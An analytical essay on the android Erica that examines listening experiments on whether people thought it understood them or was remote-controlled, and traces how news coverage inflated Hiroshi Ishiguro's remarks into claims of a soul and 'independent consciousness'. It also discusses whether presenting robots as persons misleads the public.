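Minato and colleagues report a test with 25 people, whose average age was 46. The researchers told them the android had two modes, autonomous and remote-controlled, and asked them to talk with it without telling them which one was on. It was autonomous every time. Afterwards each person rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they thought somebody was operating it. The researchers counted 12 people as believing to some degree that it was remote-controlled, which is the "half" in the paper's summary. The 11 people may have taken part in an earlier or separate trial.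 The figures aren't comparable in any case, since being certain is a much higher standard than suspecting to some degree.

The result of 12 out of 25 is hard to interpret because Minato and colleagues had no comparison group that talked with a remote-controlled Erica. The instructions had raised the possibility of a hidden operator, so participants who couldn't tell might well have split about evenly. The autonomous version would have done as well as a human if only half of the visitors to an operated Erica had suspected an operator, but much worse if nearly all of them had. Minato and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on what participants expected an autonomous robot to be able to do. In interviews, some of those who judged Erica to be autonomous seem to have noticed failures in turn-taking and badly timed murmurs of attention.

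The test can show that Erica's behaviour resembles a human's, but it also doesn't measure whether people attribute a mind to Erica. A visitor who suspects a hidden operator is attributing a mind to the operator, and has less reason to think the robot understands anything, because the operator would explain its sensible replies. To learn what people believe about Erica itself, researchers would have to tell them that a program controlled the robot and then ask what they thought it could understand or feel.

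### Did they think Erica understood them?

The listening experiment by Inoue and colleagues comes closer to answering that question. Twenty people aged 70 to 90 each had two seven-minute conversations with Erica, one about a memorable trip and one about something delicious they had eaten. Erica was autonomous in one conversation, while one of two amateur actresses spoke through it in the other, imitating its synthetic voice and keeping to the same kinds of response as the program. The researchers randomized the order.

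The participants rated 19 statements from 1 to 7. These are five of the average scores. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two versions were really equal.

| Statement | Autonomous | Human-operated | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot was easy to talk with | 4.9 | 5.4 | 0.116 |
| The robot listened with focus | 5.6 | 5.7 | 0.681 |
| The robot understood the talk | 5.0 | 5.9 | 0.002 |
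| The robot showed empathy towards me | 5.1 | 5.8 | 0.015 |
| A human was operating the robot | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.286 |

The human-operated version scored half a point higher on ease of talking, and 20 people are too few to show that the two versions were equal. The difference in understanding is the best supported in the table. The result on empathy needs more caution, because with 19 statements, about one should have a p-value below 0.05 by chance alone.

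Participants gave the autonomous Erica 5 out of 7 for understanding, although its speech recogniser got about a third of the words wrong and the program mostly matched nouns and emotional words. When one participant explained that a woman gets angry if he does not start eating while the food is hot, the program detected "angry" and Erica answered, "That is bad." The participants may have meant only that Erica behaved like someone who understands, but this is still mind attribution in the ordinary sense of treating a thing as though it understands, and it did not depend on believing that a person was operating Erica.

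The last row of the table is a problem for the multimodal Turing test. People were no more inclined to suspect an operator when there was one. The average was slightly lower, though the difference could easily be chance. So in the operated conversations, participants mostly heard a woman's understanding and credited it to the robot. An important difference between the two experiments is that Minato's participants had heard that an operator was possible, while those in Kyoto's Wizard-of-Oz sessions believed the robot was autonomous. Still, the ratings suggest that people can be poor at judging whether there is a hidden operator.

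People's behaviour was a better guide. *Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors* compares 109 listening sessions run by a human operator with 100 run by a program. With the operator, people spoke about 9 per cent faster and laughed in 4.0 per cent of their stretches of speech, compared with 2.4 per cent with the program. They were responding to differences in the conversation without being told what caused them. The sessions took place over several years and covered different subjects, so the operator may not account for the whole difference.

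Research on other robots has found a similar gap between what people report and how they behave. Sam Thellman, Maartje de Graaf and Tom Ziemke reviewed 155 empirical studies in *Mental State Attribution to Robots* (2022) and found conflicts between studies that asked people directly and studies that recorded behaviour or brain activity. They also found that people generally attribute more of a mind to robots than to computers, and less than to humans, and that this depends on the robot's appearance and behaviour and the person's age and motivation.

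People's answers may also depend on which part of a mind researchers ask about. In a 2007 survey by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, people credited a sociable robot called Kismet with some ability to plan and act, but with almost no ability to feel things such as hunger, fear or pain. Erica's visitors might have made the same distinction. In the experiments with Erica, researchers asked them whether it understood, whether it showed empathy and whether somebody was operating it, but not whether it could feel anything or had a soul.

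## "Independent consciousness": how news reports changed the claim

### The newsreader story

In January 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that Erica would become a television newsreader in Japan that April. "We're going to replace one of the newscasters with the android," Ishiguro told the Journal. According to a summary in Adweek, people would still choose and write the stories, Erica would read them aloud, and the developers had not yet worked out how to handle breaking news. The summary does not mention a soul or consciousness.

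Other outlets soon rewrote the story and added material from the Guardian's 2017 film, which some publications had already retold loosely. When the Guardian invited readers to send Erica questions, it wrote that the android's creators "believe she has a soul" but left out why. eTeknix's *Meet Erica, the Most Advanced Autonomous Android Yet!* kept the reason, that the Japanese believe everything has a soul, but added that Erica had admitted "a self-awareness of her limited mobility". Erica had only delivered the line about hoping to leave its room.

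Consciousness first appeared in the coverage on 30 January 2018, when the Daily Mail's *Robot Erica is set to become a TV news anchor in Japan* (Weston, 2018) attributed a prediction about it to Ishiguro. Robotics and Automation News, a trade site, published a stronger version the same day. In February, the trend-spotting site Trend Hunter ran a short item, *This Japanese Robot is Set to Become the First TV News Anchor* (Kurcin, 2018), and two days later the Oman Observer published *Erica the robot to become TV news anchor in Japan* (2018). GOOD's *Creepy Japanese Robot 'With A Soul' Will Replace A Human News Anchor* also appeared before the television debut.

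| Date | Report | Wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The Guardian's call for questions | creators "believe she has a soul" | Omits the argument that everything has a soul |
| 30 January 2018 | Weston, Daily Mail | "may soon have an 'independent consciousness'" | Adds consciousness, as a prediction |
| 30 January 2018 | Robotics and Automation News | "is capable of 'independent consciousness'" | Drops "may" and "soon" |
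| 8 February 2018 | Kurcin, Trend Hunter | "not only developed a personality, but also a soul" | Makes the soul something Erica acquired |
| 10 February 2018 | Oman Observer | "may even soon have an independent consciousness" | Restores "may" but drops the quotation marks |
| Early 2018 | GOOD | "the humanoid robot 'with a soul'" | Drops the speaker |

"Capable of" is ambiguous, since a person in dreamless sleep is capable of consciousness without being conscious. Robotics and Automation News therefore did not strictly report that Erica was having experiences, but it did credit the existing machine with an ability that the Mail had placed in the future. The same article gives the fullest English version of the soul argument, starting with "In Japan, we never distinguish between people and others," but it gives no argument for the claim about consciousness.

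The Mail changed the soul claim in a different way. Weston wrote that an unnamed person had described Erica as so realistic that it could "have a soul". This makes having a soul depend on how realistic the android is, whereas Ishiguro argued that everything has a soul, which would include a crude robot. Specktor's *Meet Erica, Japan's Next Robot News Anchor*, a Live Science article that cites the Mail, then attributed the description to Erica's creator. Ishiguro is not known to have made this argument, and it does not fit the one he did make.

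Reports also changed smaller details. Verrycken quotes Erica as saying in the film that robots can be warm, sweet and caring. According to Documentary Storm, this is how the team wished to portray the android, while the Mail presented it as Ishiguro's own description of Erica. Specktor reported that Ishiguro had originally designed Erica to be a receptionist. The Oman Observer presented this as a childhood ambition: "When she was much younger, she wanted to be a receptionist".

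Some writers were more careful. Aljojo (2018), in *JAPAN*, published by Asia Media on 12 March, described building intention into the robot as Ishiguro's "ultimate goal, and challenge", and so as something not yet achieved. Even careful journalists could change his emphasis. Verrycken's article in De Tijd has the quotation "A robot with consciousness? Why not?" beneath its title. In the interview, only the words "Why not?" are Ishiguro's, and he then agreed that nobody knew how to make a conscious robot.

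The joint interview in Vienna also shows how much wording can vary without anyone inventing anything. In Verrycken's Dutch, Ishiguro says that *everything* has a soul, while in Traxler's German he says that *many* things, including robots, have "something like a soul". The German version is a weaker claim, and "many" alone does not establish the conclusion about Erica, because a robot might not be one of those things. Ishiguro may have said both during the hour, or one journalist may have tidied his English.

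### Where the phrase came from

The source of the phrase "independent consciousness" has not been traced. The Mail put it in quotation marks, but British newspapers also use these for claims they don't want to vouch for, and Weston doesn't say on what occasion Ishiguro said it. The only report that does is IBTimes UK's *Meet Erica, the eerily human-like Japanese robot*, which says he told the Guardian that Erica has a soul and could have an independent consciousness "sometime in future".

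This would point to the film or to an earlier Guardian interview. But Documentary Storm and eTeknix summarise the film without mentioning a forecast of consciousness. IBTimes UK also relied on the Mail for part of its article, so it may have taken the phrase from there and assumed it had the same source as the remark about the soul. The Wall Street Journal is a less likely origin. Adweek and Specktor retell its story without the phrase, and IBTimes UK credits the Journal for other details but not for this one. This evidence is inconclusive, since a summary can easily leave out an aside.

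A journalist may also have paraphrased two remarks quoted by Weston as a forecast of "independent consciousness". Dylan Glas, the android's chief architect, said the team wants a robot "which can think and act and do everything completely on its own". Ishiguro explained in 2014 that making androids means examining what emotion, awareness and thinking are. If the phrase came from combining these remarks, it confused autonomy with experience. Few people would conclude that a robot vacuum cleaner is aware because it finds its way round a room on its own.

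### Erica Aoi, employee

The broadcaster in the newsreader story turned out to be Nippon TV, which announced its "first android employee", Ms Erica Aoi, on 3 April 2018 (Nippon TV 2018). Her surname combines "AI" with the Ø in the company's logo. The announcement includes a statement in the robot's name, in which Aoi is "truly honored" to join the company, wants to become useful as quickly as possible, and will apply her talents to learning the work of "my older colleagues". As with Erica's lines in the film, a person almost certainly wrote this statement.

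Hiroyuki Fukuda, the president of the programming division, spoke in the same manner, saying that Erica would learn from experienced colleagues how to vocalise properly and choose the right words. He also said the company was "not aiming for alternatives to humans", which is in tension with Ishiguro's January remark about replacing a newscaster. Ishiguro's comment in the announcement was restrained. He said he would be delighted if the world learned about android technology through Erica's activities. Nobody in the announcement claimed that Erica had a soul or consciousness.

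Erica was to appear live on the daily show *PON!* on 5 April, then as an assistant in a segment on digital trends, and was also to read news in English online. ContentAsia (2018), a trade publication, reported that the debut on *PON!* took place. It called the android "multi-lingual", although Nippon TV had listed multilingual communication among the experiments still to come. The exaggeration was small, because Erica had spoken English in the Guardian's film, but it was another case of the press reporting a plan as an accomplishment.

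The laboratory and the film-makers had presented Erica as if it were a person before the broadcaster did. The laboratory gave Erica an age, 23, and Ishiguro called himself its father. In the film, Erica calls him "Ishiguro-sensei" and answers questions about its hopes and dreams, and the Guardian then asked the public for more questions to put to it. Robotics and Automation News attributes to Ishiguro another remark from the film, "Erica is very excited to interact with people," which suggested that Erica had feelings without any exaggeration by newspapers. Glas also appears in the film and may have said it instead, but either way the remark came from the laboratory. The film came out more than a year before the first dated evidence that the desire software was running.

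Ishiguro's laboratory had used scripted personality for publicity before. According to a caption to Traxler's interview, when the laboratory presented Kodomoroid, a remote-controlled newsreading android, in 2014, the robot joked that Ishiguro was looking more and more like a robot himself. TechKnow's *Social Robots*, a television programme made after the summer of 2017, describes Erica more plainly, as a new kind of entity that is neither alive nor really a person, but that people can interact with as they would with a person.

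Reporters have continued to interview Ishiguro's robots since the newsreader story. In *This professor asked his robot clone about the future*, an Associated Press report from a robotics summit in Tokyo on 28 May 2026, Kageyama (2026) wrote that Ishiguro's mechanical double answered a question about the meaning of robots as well as he did, "if not better". The double replied, "Robots are the mirror of human beings." Ishiguro had said nearly the same in the Google Arts & Culture interview of 2019, where he called the robot "a kind of mirror that reflects humanity". According to Nautilus, he loaded his books and interviews into the latest double, which uses a large language model. The robot was therefore probably repeating his own opinion.

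### What Ishiguro said about consciousness

Ishiguro did talk about conscious robots. When Traxler asked in 2018 whether it was possible to create consciousness and desire, he answered, "Of course!" His reason was that scientists wouldn't work on it if they thought it impossible. This explains his motivation but doesn't show that he was right, since people have also worked hard on perpetual motion machines. His ten-year timetable means that he did not think he had already succeeded.

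He then asked whether the journalists thought that *he* was conscious. They said they did, and when he asked why, they said it was a feeling. He said they would probably change their minds if he opened his body and they saw mechanical parts everywhere, and they agreed. He concluded that nobody can establish consciousness objectively.

The example shows that people judge consciousness by indirect signs and revise their judgment quickly, but there could still be a fact that they are right or wrong about. A doctor may decide that a patient is faking pain and then change her mind on seeing an X-ray, but the patient was either in pain or not all along. The argument is also a problem for Ishiguro's own ambition, because if nobody can establish objectively whether something is conscious, nobody could show in 2028 whether he had succeeded. He could avoid this by counting a robot as conscious once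 people feel that it is, which would suit his view that humanity is something people sense. But then he would be predicting how people will react to robots, and few readers would have understood "independent consciousness" that way.

In the 2019 interview for the Barbican, he said that without intentions and desires, a robot "cannot have consciousness or emotions". He gave no argument for this, and one can at least imagine a creature that sees colours but wants nothing. Even if he was right that desires are necessary, they may not be sufficient. So by his own standard, the desire software that his colleagues built would be at most a first step towards consciousness.

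His more recent statements have a different emphasis. In the Nautilus interview of March 2026, he said he had just finished a proposal on how to form an "ego", which he defined as the collection of personalities that one person shows to family, students and colleagues. He did not claim that any of his robots was conscious. On 24 August, the Tokyo museum MoN Takanawa (2026) published a conversation between Ishiguro and the musician Kitagawa about the pavilion Ishiguro produced for the 2025 Expo in Osaka. Visitors to the pavilion saw a story about a grandmother who may either die or live on as an android. Ishiguro thought it important that the granddaughter is the one who wants her to become an android. He again treated being human as a status that other people give, and said that "the only way to become human" is for society to recognise you.

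Recognition might well settle the android's legal position, but it is harder to see how it could settle whether the grandmother will still be there, which is what she would most want to know. If the android has no experiences, or has experiences that aren't hers, then she has died, even if her family treats the replacement warmly. On this account, an android could become human without anyone finding out whether it is conscious, which is very different from announcing that consciousness is coming soon.

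### Does the presentation mislead people?

Verrycken reports that many AI researchers find humanoid robots irritating precisely because they seem to be alive. They most often criticize Sophia, a robot made by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. Sophia spoke at the United Nations and received Saudi citizenship in the autumn of 2017. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher, called Sophia's supposed intelligence "bullshit", and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, agreed with her, but neither was talking about Erica.

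Their criticism applies to Erica only in part. Ishiguro's colleagues published papers explaining how Erica chose its lines and where it failed, so anyone who read them could check what it was doing. Viewers of a daily television show are unlikely to have read them. For them, a new employee's message of gratitude has much the same effect as a grant of citizenship, because it gives the machine a status that normally belongs to people. Whether many viewers were misled is unknown. The announcement was partly a joke, and some may have enjoyed it as one.

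Janina Loh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, told Verrycken that Ishiguro's work was fantastic but still felt "a bit of a gimmick". Loh would rather see robots in many different forms, since people are diverse and form relationships with all sorts of things. This complaint is milder than Bryson's, because it is about the value of copying the human form so closely and doesn't imply that anybody was deceived.

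In the same article, Ishiguro replied that people will learn to interact with robots only if the robots resemble them. He also rejected, at least for his own androids, the idea of the "uncanny valley", in which robots become unsettling when they look almost human. Everyone enjoys talking with a robot, he said, and only those that look like zombies are creepy. But according to Traxler's article, Ishiguro uses more abstract robots with children and old people because he has observed that androids put them off. Enjoyment also doesn't answer Bryson's kind of objection, since people can enjoy a conversation and still be wrong about what they are talking to. Ishiguro came closer to an answer when he told Traxler that he does "honest research" and that for him a robot is a tool with which he has no personal relationship.

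Mark Coeckelbergh, who invited Ishiguro to Vienna, defended the androids as a provocation. He told Verrycken that what a robot is depends strongly on how people experience it, and that Ishiguro's work forces them to think about the difference between a human and a machine. He also wanted engineers, social scientists and philosophers to discuss the moral status of robots while there was still time to influence the technology, instead of leaving it to companies. His argument is a good reason to show Erica to philosophers in a lecture hall, who know that it is a machine and can ask how it works. It is a weaker defence of a press release in the robot's name, because people can't reflect on the difference between a person and a program if nobody tells them which one wrote the words.
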